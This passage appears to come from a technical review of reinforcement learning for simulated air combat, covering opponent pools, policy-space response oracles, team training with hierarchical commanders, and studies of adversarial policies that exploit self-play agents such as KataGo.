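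A league like this needs a lot of computing power. Its twelve agents each used 32 specialised processors for 44 days, or about 46 processor-years in total. *TStarBot-X* (2020) describes an attempt to follow AlphaStar's setup with five agents, which generated games at 1/73 of AlphaStar's speed and learned from them at 1/30. The pool in the second drone study needed only five and a half hours on one desktop machine, because its simulator was fast and it trained only two networks. PHANG-MAN's simulator was much slower, so a league of a dozen such agents would need far more computing time.

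### Letting a table of results choose the mixture

Prioritised sampling looks only at how the current learner does. Policy-space response oracles, the method that Lanctot and colleagues introduced, also use the results of the pool members against each other. For a two-sided fight between equal aircraft, the basic version works like this:

1. Start with a small pool, for instance a single policy that acts at random.
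2. Let every member fight every other member many times, and record the average results in a payoff table.
3. Treat the table as a small game in which each side's only choice is which pool member to send. Compute an equilibrium mixture for this game.
4. Freeze the pool and train a new policy by reinforcement learning against opponents drawn from that mixture.
5. Add the new policy to the pool, run the missing fights, and return to step 3.

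In the three-tactic game, the method reaches zero exploitability after two rounds of training, whereas fictitious play only approaches it gradually. If the pool starts with A, the first round adds C, which beats A. The equilibrium of this two-member pool is to play C every time, so the second round adds B, the best response to C. The pool now holds all three tactics, and its equilibrium is to play each a third of the time.

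The equilibrium calculation also gets the proportions right in the uneven variant of the game, where C should make up two-thirds of the choices.

As with fictitious play, the result is a mixture of policies from the pool, and any one of them may be very brittle. B, the last policy to join, trained only against C and loses to A nine times in ten.

Lanctot and colleagues point out another weakness, which is that an equilibrium mixture may give some pool members no weight, so the new policy never learns what to do in the situations they create. They therefore give every member a minimum probability, much as Pope and colleagues did. This makes the equilibrium somewhat less precise but gives the policy wider experience.

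The payoff table can also take many fights to fill. A pool of thirty policies has 435 pairings, so running 100 fights for each takes 43,500 fights, comparable to one of PHANG-MAN's training runs. Even then, the standard error of each win rate is up to five percentage points. Adding a policy to a pool of this size takes only about 3,000 more fights, but the new policy also needs a full training run of its own.

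Lanctot and colleagues also describe a faster, parallel version with a fixed number of levels that all train at once. Each level responds to the levels below it and regularly loads fresh copies of their policies. It estimates the mixture from recent games, so it doesn't need the full table. The drawback is that the copies are always slightly out of date.

### A hundred copies or three different pilots

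A large pool may contain very little variety. In the three-tactic game, for example, a pool of 100 policies might have 98 that play A, one that plays B and one that plays C. Under uniform sampling, the learner meets A in 98 per cent of its fights, settles on C, and stays highly exploitable. Prioritised sampling helps, because a learner that plays C would meet B in 40 per cent of its fights. But it would still spend 48 per cent of its training on the 98 copies of A, which it already beats. A pool with one policy of each kind would cover the same tactics in far less training time.

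The number of different tactics a pool needs probably depends on how skilled its players are. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) picture a game's strategies as a spinning top, where height is skill and width is the number of strategies at that level that beat each other in cycles. The shape is narrow at the lowest skill levels, where players lose to nearly everyone, and at the highest, where only a few styles survive. It is widest in the middle, where many styles each beat some of the others, so a learner can keep changing style without improving. If air combat has this shape, a pool needs the most variety when its policies can fly and shoot but still have obvious weaknesses.

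Czarnecki and colleagues tested this on board and other games by generating around 1,000 players per game, mostly from search programs with different search depths and random seeds. They sorted the players into layers. The first layer contains the players in an equilibrium mixture of the whole set. Removing them and computing a new equilibrium gives the second layer, and so on. In games that people play for fun, the middle layers were the largest.

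If a pool contains every strategy in one layer, any policy that beats every member of the pool provably comes from a better layer. For example, suppose a fourth pilot, D, aims so well that it beats A, B and C. A learner facing only A can win by switching to C, which is no improvement overall. If the pool contains all three, the learner has to find something like D, because none of A, B and C beats every member.

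Reinforcement learning doesn't quite meet the theorem's condition, because it maximises the average result against the pool and may produce an agent that loses to one member. Prioritised sampling brings it closer by giving more weight to opponents that still beat the agent. A trainer also can't know when the pool covers a whole layer, since that would require a list of every possible strategy.

Czarnecki and colleagues also tested how large a pool needs to be. They started with the weakest players and repeatedly replaced the oldest pool member with the weakest player that beat the pool on average, to imitate a learner that improves as little as possible. Small pools kept cycling without making progress. Above a critical size, which depended on the game, the pool reached the strongest players in almost every experiment. No size was enough in an artificial game made up purely of cycles, while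 a single opponent was enough in one decided purely by skill.

None of this evidence comes from a flight simulator, and the layers don't narrow at the top in every game. In Colonel Blotto, where both players secretly divide their troops among several battlefields, the layers widen as play improves. A missile duel in which neither side sees the other's launch might be somewhat similar, and its pool would then have to keep growing.

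Trainers can measure the variety in a pool by behaviour or by results. Vinyals and colleagues, for instance, counted how many of each type of unit their agents built. An air combat team could compare altitudes, speeds and firing distances, but two policies can fly very differently and still lose to the same enemies. Measures based on results avoid this problem. One simple version counts how many members the equilibrium mixture uses, which gives three for the pool of 98 As, one B and one C. Another, relative population performance, compares two pools:

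$$\text{RPP} = \sum_{i,j} p_i\, P_{ij}\, q_j.$$

Here P is the average result of member i of the first pool against member j of the second, with a win worth 1 and a loss −1, and p and q are the pools' equilibrium mixtures against each other. A positive value means that the first pool is stronger when both are sampled from these mixtures. Adding a second copy of A to a pool leaves the value unchanged, while adding a tactic that exploits the other pool can raise it. But a measure like this depends only on results against existing opponents, so two policies with identical results today might perform very differently against a new enemy.

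### Could well-tuned self-play do as well?

The reputation of opponent pools may come partly from comparisons with poorly tuned algorithms. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé et al., 2025) compared seven learning algorithms on five games, which were a dice game and hidden-move versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex, a small board game. Unlike a flight simulator, these games are small enough to calculate exploitability exactly.

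Three of the algorithms were general-purpose policy-gradient methods trained in self-play, including proximal policy optimization. These methods directly adjust the probability of each action according to how well it worked out. The others included neural fictitious self-play and policy-space response oracles. The team tried 50 settings of each algorithm on each game, then ran the best five again with ten new random seeds, for over 7,000 runs in total. None of the more elaborate algorithms did better than the general-purpose ones. Policy-space response oracles succeeded only occasionally, in one of the five games.

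Plain self-play can go round in circles, so this result needs an explanation. The team points to magnetic mirror descent, one of the three policy-gradient methods, which updates the policy by

$$\pi_{t+1} = \arg\max_{\pi}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\,q(a) - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi, m) - \tfrac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_t)\Big].$$

The first term favours actions with a high value q. The second pulls the policy towards a fixed reference policy m, such as one that chooses every action equally often, and α sets the strength of the pull. The third keeps the new policy close to the current one, with η as the step size. KL measures how much two policies differ. In the three-tactic game, a learner without the last two terms jumps from A to C to B. With them, it can move gradually towards an even mixture, which is the equilibrium. Proximal policy optimization has parts that do similar jobs, including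 a bonus for varied choices, but Rudolph and colleagues note that researchers usually set this bonus lower than these games require.

In *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence*, Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2024) gave some theoretical support for this by proving that a policy-gradient method in self-play can approach the equilibrium of a slightly altered game. The alteration has the same role as the pull in the formula. The guarantee covers the best version reached during training, which may not be the last.

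Rudolph and colleagues list aerial combat among the applications where simpler methods might work better, but they stress that they haven't proved their hypothesis. Four of their five games are similar to each other. They tested only the original forms of neural fictitious self-play and policy-space response oracles, stopped every run at 10 million steps, and may have missed good settings. Policy-space response oracles must train many policies one after another, so the step limit probably hurts that method most. The comparison also didn't include a league with exploiters or a half-and-half mixture like the drone study's.

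The bonus for varied choices may do much less to prevent cycles in a dogfight than in tic-tac-toe. Choosing moves at random in tic-tac-toe amounts to choosing tactics at random, but in a dogfight with 50 decisions a second, random stick movements largely cancel out and the aircraft still follows the same plan. The bonus could work better in missile combat, where the policy picks from a few commands such as turning or launching.

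Even so, the criticism applies to the evidence for pools. The second drone study doesn't describe separate tuning for the pursuers that trained only against the latest opponent, so tuning them properly might shrink the pool's large lead. A fair test would tune both methods with equal effort and give them the same total simulation time, including time spent training pool members. It would then train a new challenger against each finished policy.

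## What changes when teams of aircraft fight each other?

A policy that flies in a team can come to depend on its teammates' habits as well as its opponents', and a varied pool of opponents doesn't correct the dependence on teammates. In team fights, it is also harder to tell which aircraft's actions led to the win, and each aircraft sees only part of the fight. Policies trained with two or three aircraft a side have won with ten, but against opponents whose policies came from the same training.

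### Whose win was it?

In a duel, only one pilot could have earned the reward for a win, but when a team shares a reward, it also goes to pilots who did nothing. If one aircraft shoots down both enemies while its wingman circles at the edge of the map, training reinforces the circling along with the shooting. Working out which aircraft deserves the reward is called the credit assignment problem, and a teammate that learns to leave the work to others is called a lazy agent. Rewarding each aircraft only for its own kills avoids rewarding idle teammates, but it also gives nothing to a pilot who lures an enemy into a teammate's sights.

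Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues built a fast two-dimensional simulator for team dogfights in *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat Maneuvering* (2023) and extended the work in *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025). There are two aircraft types, and each team has at least one of each. One type is agile and carries rockets, and its gun reaches 2 km. The other is slower, but its gun reaches 4.5 km.

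In the extended study, Selmonaj and colleagues compared individual rewards with shared rewards, which added half of the teammate's reward to each aircraft's own. Shared rewards did worst in tests. During training, the agile aircraft's average reward rose and the slower one's fell, although both had averaged about 1 under individual rewards. If these averages include the shared half, the reward that the slower aircraft earned itself must have dropped by at least a third. The team sees this as a sign of lazy agents and kept the individual rewards.

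Aircraft can also shoot down their own teammates. The standard reward penalised only the aircraft that fired. When the victim was penalised as well, friendly kills became rarer but draws increased, apparently because the pilots had become more cautious.

Li and colleagues combine team and individual rewards in two-against-two missile fights. The reward includes the team's result at the end of the fight. Each aircraft also earns points for pointing its nose at an enemy and loses points when a missile is close.

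### Training with the full picture

In flight, each aircraft acts on partial information. The fighting policy in the two-dimensional studies observes only its own aircraft, the nearest enemy and the nearest teammate. Its teammates are learning too, so an action that worked early in training may stop working later for reasons that don't appear in the policy's observations.

Centralised training with decentralised execution reduces this problem. An actor-critic algorithm needs its critic, the network that estimates future reward, only during training. The critic can therefore receive every aircraft's observations and actions, while the policy still receives only its own aircraft's view. If an enemy outside that view is about to win the fight, the critic can take it into account, and the policy gets less misleading feedback. After training, the aircraft fly without the critic, and the probability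 of a set of actions is

$$\pi(a^1,\dots,a^n \mid o^1,\dots,o^n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \pi^i(a^i \mid o^i),$$

where oⁱ is what aircraft i observes and aⁱ is its action. The product means that the aircraft choose independently once each has made its observation.

Many teams also use shared policies, in which all aircraft of one type fly with copies of the same network. The network learns from the experience of all of them and can be used in a team of any size.

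Selmonaj and colleagues compared this arrangement with two others in three-against-three fights. A single network controlling the whole team did worse in both training and tests. Separate networks with separate critics learned almost as well but did worse in tests. These networks lacked both the central critic and the shared experience, so the second comparison shows that the combination works well but not which part matters.

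### Five levels of opponent

The 2023 study trained its fighting policy in two-against-two fights against five levels of opponent, carrying the policy over from each level to the next.

| Level | Opponents |
|---|---|
| 1 | Static |
| 2 | Random manoeuvres |
| 3 | A script that attacks the nearest aircraft and sometimes flees |
| 4 | The policy from level 3 |
| 5 | A mixture of policies from the earlier levels |

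The opponents also carried more ammunition, with 400 gun rounds and eight rockets against the learners' 200 and five.

To test the curriculum, Selmonaj and colleagues trained the same network directly against the level 3 script. In the extended study, they report that the curriculum version did better in both training and tests. But the comparison stops at level 3, so it supports starting with easy opponents but doesn't test the self-play and mixture that follow. The curriculum version may also have trained for longer, since it had already trained on two levels before it faced the script.

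Training against easy opponents doesn't always help. In *Mastering air combat game with deep reinforcement learning*, a 2023 preprint on single aircraft with missiles, Zhu, Kuang and colleagues first trained an agent against a target that flew straight. The agent won about 90 per cent of those fights, but only about 40 per cent against a rule-based opponent that could attack and evade. Mixing the two opponents during training improved that win rate, and training against the rule-based opponent from the start raised it to 56 per cent.

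Zhu and colleagues blame plasticity loss, in which a network that has settled on one solution has trouble learning another. They also observed that the agent dropped its defensive skills once it had learned to attack, but training against a target that only flies straight would explain this just as well. In the two-dimensional studies, by contrast, the random opponents also fire, so pilots have some reason to avoid them from level 2 onwards. An easy opponent seems useful if it lets beginners practise a skill they will need later, and harmful if it rewards them for neglecting one.

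### From two a side to five or ten

Selmonaj and colleagues then tested the level 5 policy against the level 4 policy in teams of up to five. The learners could still fight effectively, but the share of draws rose with team size. The researchers suggest that the policy had reached the limit of what it could learn.

The scoring rule could be a simpler explanation, because a team wins only if it destroys every enemy before time runs out. Suppose each enemy has a 90 per cent chance of being shot down in time, independently of the others. A team then destroys all of them with probability 0.9² = 81 per cent at two a side, 59 per cent at five and 35 per cent at ten. Draws therefore become more common as teams grow, even if the aircraft fly just as well.

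Later results also suggest that the cause is the scoring rather than a limit on learning. In the extended study, which used a slightly different reward, the same kind of test showed no increase in draws, and wins rose slightly with team size. But at ten and fifteen a side, most fights were draws even with the time limit doubled. In a later three-dimensional study, Selmonaj and colleagues made test fights ten times longer than training fights because large battles otherwise ended mainly in draws. A large team's win rate therefore means little without the time limit and the loss rate.

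These tests show that a policy can transfer to larger teams, but not that it can handle unfamiliar enemies, because the level 5 policy had already trained against a mixture that included the level 4 policy.

### A commander above the pilots

The group's studies split each decision between two layers. Manoeuvre policies fly the aircraft, and a commander policy picks a manoeuvre policy for each aircraft, then picks again after a short time or when something important happens. The group trains the manoeuvre policies first and then freezes them, so they don't change while the commander learns. The commander also makes far fewer decisions than a pilot. The drawback is that it can avoid using a flawed manoeuvre policy but can't fix it.

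The 2023 commander, trained in three-against-three fights, assigned each aircraft to flee or to attack one of the three nearest enemies. It improved results for small teams, but large teams won about as often as they lost. Selmonaj and colleagues thought this was partly because the commander received data on only three enemies around each aircraft.

The extended study casts doubt on that explanation. The researchers trained 16 versions of the commander and tested each in 1,000 three-against-three fights. Versions that saw two enemies won 56 per cent of their fights on average, while versions that saw all three won 49 per cent. The extra information probably made the commander's task harder to learn, and longer training might have reversed the result. Versions that could choose which enemy to target also did better, winning 56 per cent on average, compared with 48 per cent for those that always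 sent a pilot after the nearest enemy.

The best version won 63.7 per cent of its fights and lost 16.2 per cent. Its opponents had no commander and were randomly assigned to fight or flee, in a ratio of about three to one. When the opponents always fought, the win rate fell to near 50 per cent and losses rose. The commander had already encountered the policies these opponents used, only in different proportions. Some of the drop may have occurred because the opponents were tougher, since an aircraft that never flees has more chances to shoot.

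### F-16s and A-4s

*Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* replaced the simple flight model with realistic three-dimensional simulations of the F-16 and the slower A-4. Each aircraft type has three manoeuvre policies: "engage" for getting behind an enemy, "attack" for trying to destroy it, and "defend" for keeping away from it. Selmonaj and colleagues trained them all in one-against-one fights because they expected additional aircraft to make precise flying harder to learn.

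In the last training stage, which the researchers call league play, agents train against a mixture of self-play policies. The F-16 attack policy from this stage won 64 per cent of duels against the previous stage's version and lost 15 per cent. The A-4 policy won 56 per cent and lost 19 per cent.

The league-stage policy clearly improved against the earlier version, but that version was in its training mixture. The league-stage policy had also trained for up to 30 hours longer. The study doesn't test whether another 30 hours of plain self-play could have produced a similar lead.

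The commanders then trained in three-against-three fights. Their enemies used the attack policy 40 per cent of the time, engage 40 per cent and defend 20 per cent. In the tests, the enemies were more aggressive, using attack 70 per cent of the time, engage 20 per cent and defend 10 per cent.

| Aircraft a side | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90% | 3% | 7% |
| 5 | 87% | 4% | 9% |
| 10 | 83% | 6% | 11% |

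Since the enemies flew with the same manoeuvre policies, these results isolate the value of choosing manoeuvres well. At ten a side, the commanders chose attack 72 per cent of the time, engage 21 per cent and defend 7 per cent. These were almost exactly the enemies' proportions, yet the commanders won 83 per cent of the fights. Their advantage must have come mainly from choosing the right moment and the right aircraft for each manoeuvre.

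The enemies, however, chose their manoeuvres at random, and a commander learns little about tactical defence from such opponents. An enemy commander could set a trap, for instance by having one aircraft flee to lure its pursuer in front of a second, which random enemies would do only by accident. Self-play between commanders would be an obvious next step.

The results also don't show how much the curriculum or the league contributed. Selmonaj and colleagues deliberately left out a separate test of either. They argue that their comparison with a single network that flies the aircraft directly covers both, since that network was trained with neither. That network won no fights at any team size.

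But the network also lacked the manoeuvre policies and their separate rewards, and it faced strong enemies from the start. Any one of these differences could have caused the failure. To find out what league play adds, the team could train a second set of manoeuvre policies with self-play alone for the same number of hours, give each set its own commander, and have the two sets fight each other.

### Fifty opponents and one difficulty score

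Li and colleagues published a different way to raise the difficulty in May 2026. Their method, ACE-MAPPO, adds an evolutionary search and an opponent pool to a multi-agent version of proximal policy optimization with a central critic. The pool starts with the laboratory's expert script and can grow to 50 opponents. Training works as follows:

1. The learners fight an opponent from the pool.
2. After every 20 fights, the program makes five altered copies of the learners' network and gives each ten test fights. If the best copy scores clearly higher than the original, the program blends some of its weights into the original.
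3. The current policy fights the script. If it wins more than half the time, a copy joins the pool and the target difficulty rises by 0.01, up to a limit of 0.8.
4. If the pool is too large, the program removes opponents whose difficulty is far from the learners' current level.

The difficulty Dⱼ of opponent j is its win rate against the script. The method picks that opponent with probability

$$\sigma_j \propto \exp\left(-\frac{(D_j - m)^2}{2w^2}\right),$$

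where m is the target difficulty and w is the width of the bell curve. Opponents with scores near m appear most often.

Li and colleagues want the learners to meet opponents close to their own ability. But from about the 1,000th of 2,500 training fights, the learners won around 90 per cent of the time, whereas evenly matched teams would each win half at most. Either most of the pool was too easy, or an opponent's score against the script poorly predicted how hard it was for the learners to beat.

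The researchers trained one version of their system without a curriculum, only against opponents of fixed difficulty, and attributed its high training win rate to overfitting. If they are right, its win rate should drop sharply against unfamiliar opponents, and by more than the full system's. But the training win rate could also be high because the training opponents were easier, without any overfitting. In that case, the two versions might do equally well against unfamiliar opponents.

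The published tests can't separate these explanations. Li and colleagues ran 1,000 fights between the full system and each of four other learning algorithms, and the full system did best. But they left out the version without a curriculum, and the four other algorithms had trained against the same curriculum of opponents, so those fights don't compare ways of choosing opponents. To test the overfitting explanation, the team could run the full system and the version without a curriculum against several scripts and learned policies that neither had fought before.

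The difficulty score has a more basic problem when no strategy beats all the others. In the three-tactic game, suppose the script plays A. The learner finds C, which beats the script 90 per cent of the time and enters the pool. B is the only tactic that beats C, but it wins just 10 per cent of its fights against the script, so it can never enter the pool and expose the learner's weakness. If the learner switches to B to beat the copies of C, it fails the test against the script and the pool stops growing.

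A strong script makes this less likely, because most good policies should beat it. Two opponents that each beat the script 60 per cent of the time would still get the same score, even if one won by launching early and the other by dodging and shooting back. Prioritised sampling avoids this by using the learner's own results against each opponent. The entry test would also need to change, for instance by admitting any policy that beats the current learner.

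### Pools of whole teams

Policy-space response oracles, which use a table of results to choose the training mixture, can also work with teams. *Multi-Agent Training beyond Zero-Sum with Correlated Equilibrium Meta-Solvers* (2021) notes that the mixture converges to a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. The usual way to keep that guarantee with teams is to treat each team as one player whose action combines all its members' actions.

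This player must coordinate its random choices. Suppose that two aircraft must attack from the same side, and an enemy guards either the left or the right. If the two agree on a side beforehand by tossing one coin, they find it unguarded half the time. If each tosses its own coin, they choose the same side half the time, so the attack succeeds only a quarter of the time. Aircraft that choose independently in flight therefore need to agree on a plan before the fight. For the same reason, a trainer whose pool contains whole teams should draw one stored team for each fight instead of drawing each pilot separately.

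Treating a team as one player takes far more computation as the team grows. With the ten commands used by Li and colleagues, two aircraft have 100 possible joint actions and ten aircraft have 10 billion. *Computing Ex Ante Equilibrium in Heterogeneous Zero-Sum Team Games* (2024) notes that the search space grows exponentially with the number of players, which makes this approach infeasible for large teams.

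*Leveraging Team Correlation for Approximating Equilibrium in Two-Team Zero-Sum Games* (2024) reduces the computation needed by updating teammates one after another, with each update taking the earlier ones into account. In theory, the team's reward never falls from one round to the next. The method then adds the finished team to the opponent pool. For air combat, this would put coordinated teams into the pool, which choosing each enemy's manoeuvres at random can't do.

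### Unfamiliar wingmen

Training against a pool of enemy teams still doesn't vary the learner's own teammates. Two training runs might each teach a leader and a wingman to divide two enemies between them. In the first run, the leader always takes the enemy on the left and the wingman takes the one on the right. In the second, they do the opposite. Both teams may be equally good against every possible enemy. But if a leader from the first run is paired with a wingman from the second, both will chase the enemy on the left, leaving the other free to attack them.

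The training objective J averages over starting states and opponents. For a team, it should also average over teammates. With shared policies, every teammate is a copy of the learner, so the teammate distribution contains only one policy. As in plain self-play against opponents, the learner may develop habits that work only with copies of itself.

Research on ad hoc teamwork deals with this problem. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) lists the field's main assumptions: the learner hasn't coordinated with its teammates beforehand, can't control them, and can expect them to cooperate. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Interaction* (2022) argues that the learner must train with teammates that have different policies, which amounts to a pool of partners. Some methods also try to infer a teammate's policy from its behaviour. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research*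 (2022) includes an algorithm that classifies agents' behaviour in an air combat simulator.

Two common simplifications limit how much of this research applies to air combat. According to *A Survey of Progress on Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Environment* (2023), many methods assume that the number and type of teammates stay constant during an episode, but aircraft get shot down. *Ad Hoc Teamwork in the Presence of Adversaries* (2022) found little research that included an enemy. Researchers have begun to study teammates and opponents together. *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (2025) aims to build agents that adapt to both unfamiliar teammates and unfamiliar opponents, and Selmonaj and colleagues cite a 2024 air combat study by Fan, Piao and colleagues on cooperation with unforeseen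 agents.

A basic test would mix teammates from separate training runs, as Lanctot and colleagues did with laser tag players, and compare the mixed teams' win rates with the original teams' against the same enemies. The manoeuvre policies of the F-16 study might do well, because they trained alone and observe only themselves and the nearest enemy. The commanders might not do as well, because each learned to use its own set of pilots. The question will soon matter in practice, because Selmonaj and colleagues plan to put human pilots and learned policies in the same team, and the human pilots will not be copies of any trained policy.

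## Can policies trained by self-play or against a population still be exploited?

Yes, such policies have been exploited in nearly every game where researchers have tried. Opponents trained only to beat one finished policy have defeated simulated robots, fighting-game agents and superhuman Go programs, often with far less training than the policies they beat. Training a policy against a population, or against the attacks themselves, can make the next attack need more compute but hasn't reliably prevented it. Nobody seems to have published such a test of a finished air combat policy.

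### How the test works

The tester freezes the policy under test, called the victim, and trains an opponent, called an adversarial policy, solely to beat the victim. The adversarial policy controls only its own body, stones or aircraft and can't tamper with the victim's sensors or network, but training it takes a great many games against the victim.

Suppose a win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and the two sides are equal, so the value of the game is 0.5. If an attacker averages 0.9, the victim's exploitability is at least 0.4. An average of 0.45 would prove little, since the attacker may have been weak.

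Testers can tighten this lower bound by training several attackers and keeping the best. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) describes a test with three attackers, each built by a different method. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), on a program that plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker, describes a separate attacker for each seat at the table. An air combat team could similarly train one attacker for head-on starts and another for starts behind the victim. The team should then retest the best attacker in new fights, because the highest of several noisy win rates is usually partly due to luck.

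### Blockers that never stood up

Gleave and colleagues trained attackers against the simulated robots that Bansal and colleagues had trained by self-play against earlier versions. The robots had trained for 680 million to 1.36 billion steps. Each attacker trained for 20 million steps, less than 3 per cent as many, in about eight hours on four processor cores.

In a game called You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner has to get past a humanoid blocker to reach a finish line. The normal blocker won 47 per cent of the time. An attacker in the blocker's place won 86 per cent of the time without ever standing up. It dropped to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched.

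The attacker must have done something more specific than confuse the runner with strange behaviour, because a blocker that moved at random and one that didn't move at all each won less than 1 per cent of the time. To find out what, Gleave and colleagues hid the attacker by replacing the runner's view of its opponent with a fixed, typical position. The blinded runner beat the attacker 99 per cent of the time, far more often than the runner that could see. Against the normal blocker, though, the blinded runner lost 78 per cent of its games, much worse than the runner that could see.

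The attack worked less well in sumo, where a robot that falls over loses. The attacker learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88 per cent of fights while trying to tackle it, but against two others the attacker won only 62 and 45 per cent of fights, less than ordinary trained opponents did. Gleave and colleagues had also changed the rules so that a robot that fell before its opponent touched it lost, whereas originally it got a draw. Some of the attacker's sumo wins may therefore come from falls that would have counted as draws when the victim was trained.

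Attackers did much worse in sumo between four-legged "ants" than between humanoids. Gleave and colleagues suggest that an ant attacker has fewer ways to confuse the victim, because its joints determine only 15 of the numbers the victim observes, compared with 24 for a humanoid. A four-legged body is also harder to topple, which could explain part of the difference.

Training the runner against the attacker cut that attacker's win rate from 87 to about 10 per cent, but the runner lost its ability to play against the normal blocker. Training against both opponents mostly fixed this, although the normal blocker still won 57 per cent of the time, up from 48 before retraining. Gleave and colleagues then trained new attackers against the two retrained runners. These won at least as often as the first attacker had, but by a different method, lying down where the runner would trip over them. Tripping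 is a recognisable way to block a runner, so retraining may have removed the strangest weakness but left an ordinary one.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

The robots may have been exploitable only because they weren't very good at their games. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2023) tested whether a stronger player could also be exploited, using KataGo, a Go program trained by self-play and the strongest publicly available at the time. Before each move, KataGo searches possible continuations, and its strength depends largely on how many positions it examines, counted in visits. At 4,096 visits per move, it is already much stronger than the best human players.

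Go players take turns placing stones, and capture a group of enemy stones by surrounding it. The first attacker secured one corner, scattered a few stones elsewhere, and waited for KataGo to pass. The attacker then passed too, which ended the game. Under the computer rules that KataGo had trained with, the scattered stones cancelled most of KataGo's territory, so the attacker won. Without search, KataGo lost 99.9 per cent of these games. Training the attacker took 20.4 days on one V100 graphics processor, or 0.13 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo.

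A simple patch that stopped KataGo from passing too early defeated this attacker completely, so Wang and colleagues trained a second one against the patched program. They used a curriculum, as an air combat team might, starting the attacker against an early, weak version of KataGo without search. It moved to later versions as it started to win, then faced the latest version with more and more search. The training took 2,223 processor-days, about 14 per cent of the processor time used to train KataGo.

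The second attacker lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones around a smaller enemy group, then surrounds and captures the ring. For most of the game, KataGo's network estimates its chance of winning at more than 99 per cent, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. The attacker won all 1,048 games against the patched program playing without search. Against the unpatched program, it won 97 per cent of games at 4,096 visits per move. It won 82 per cent at a million visits and 72 per cent at ten million, with 50 games played at each of these two settings. At ten million visits, a single move takes over an hour on a good home computer.

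Both attackers beat the Go program KataGo but lose to amateurs, and KataGo beats any amateur. This cycle shows that Go is non-transitive even at a superhuman level, although the spinning-top picture of strategy suggests that such cycles should become rarer among the strongest players.

The training objective helps explain the cycle. Self-play gave KataGo little incentive to build large rings, so misjudging them hardly affected its results in training. The attacker is good at steering the game into such positions but otherwise plays badly, so an amateur who sees that the ring is in danger can save it and then faces a weak opponent.

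The weakness extended to other networks. Without retraining, the attacker won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, studied the attacker's games and used its method himself to win over 90 per cent of his games against a highly ranked KataGo bot. He won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

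### Three attempts to fix it

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 per cent of its self-play games from hand-written positions in which a ring attack was under way. This is the same remedy as varying the starting positions of a dogfight. The original attacker stopped winning, but after another 1,155 processor-days of training against the new networks, it won 47 per cent of games at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different ring.

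*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) then attacked newer KataGo networks, which had trained on more of these positions, and tried two defences of its own. The table includes the earlier results for comparison.

| Victim | Defence | Visits per move | Attacker won |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | None | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Ring positions in training | 4,096 | 47% |
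| KataGo, December 2023 | More ring positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Positions from later attacks added | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Repeated training against attackers | 65,536 | 42% |
| New Go program | Different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

Each row has its own attacker, and the attackers' training differed, so small differences between rows don't show which defence was best. No defence brought the attacker's win rate close to zero.

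All the attackers in the table capture rings. Tseng and colleagues found a different trick that works against KataGo's December 2023 network. KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, and a rule against repeating an earlier position then stops it from taking a stone back. This attacker won 91 per cent of games at 512 visits, though it did worse against deeper search. Adding ring positions to training could hardly have prevented this attack, because it does not involve rings.

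For the nine-round defence, the team alternated between training KataGo against the latest attacker and training the attacker against the improved KataGo. In each round, 18 per cent of KataGo's games were against the attacker and the rest were self-play. With modest search, the final version lost only a few per cent of its games to earlier attackers, but the last attacker still beat it 42 per cent of the time at 65,536 visits. Another attacker, which had never played the intermediate versions, was trained with less than 5 per cent as much training as the victim. It won 81 per cent of its games at 512 visits but only 4 per cent at 4,096.

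The third defence tested whether the weakness came from KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small patches. KataGo's developer suspected that such a network learns a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, which could fail on a very large ring. Tseng and colleagues trained a new Go program with a transformer, a network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. It won two of three games against professionals but still lost to ring attacks. The original attacker won 2.5 per cent of games against it at 512 visits without having trained against it. Self-play training therefore remains a likely cause, though the team doesn't rule out that a much deeper transformer would resist the attack.

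The newest network in these tests dates from May 2024, so the results don't show how well later versions of KataGo defend themselves.

### Does a population help?

None of the Go defences used a varied population of opponents. Czempin and Gleave (2022) tried this in two small games in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*. They trained a main policy against opponents that were all trained the same way and differed only in their random starting networks. The main policy and its opponents took turns learning, for 25 million steps each. Czempin and Gleave then froze the main policy and trained new attackers against it for up to 50 million steps.

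The first game was the laser tag that Lanctot and colleagues had used, except that players also lost a point for being hit. Attackers needed fewer than 15 million training steps on average to beat a victim trained by self-play. With populations of 20, 40, 60 and 80 opponents, the number of steps generally rose with population size, and at 80 it was almost double. But the defender needs 81 times as many steps to train 80 opponents and the main policy as to train one policy.

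The benefit of population training also depends on how long the attackers train. With enough training, attackers beat the population-trained victims on average, but their average score against the self-play victims fell after 20 million steps. Czempin and Gleave suspect that the attackers' training against self-play victims was unstable. Some self-play victims were also hard to beat, so training against a population may mainly reduce the risk of producing a victim that is easy to beat.

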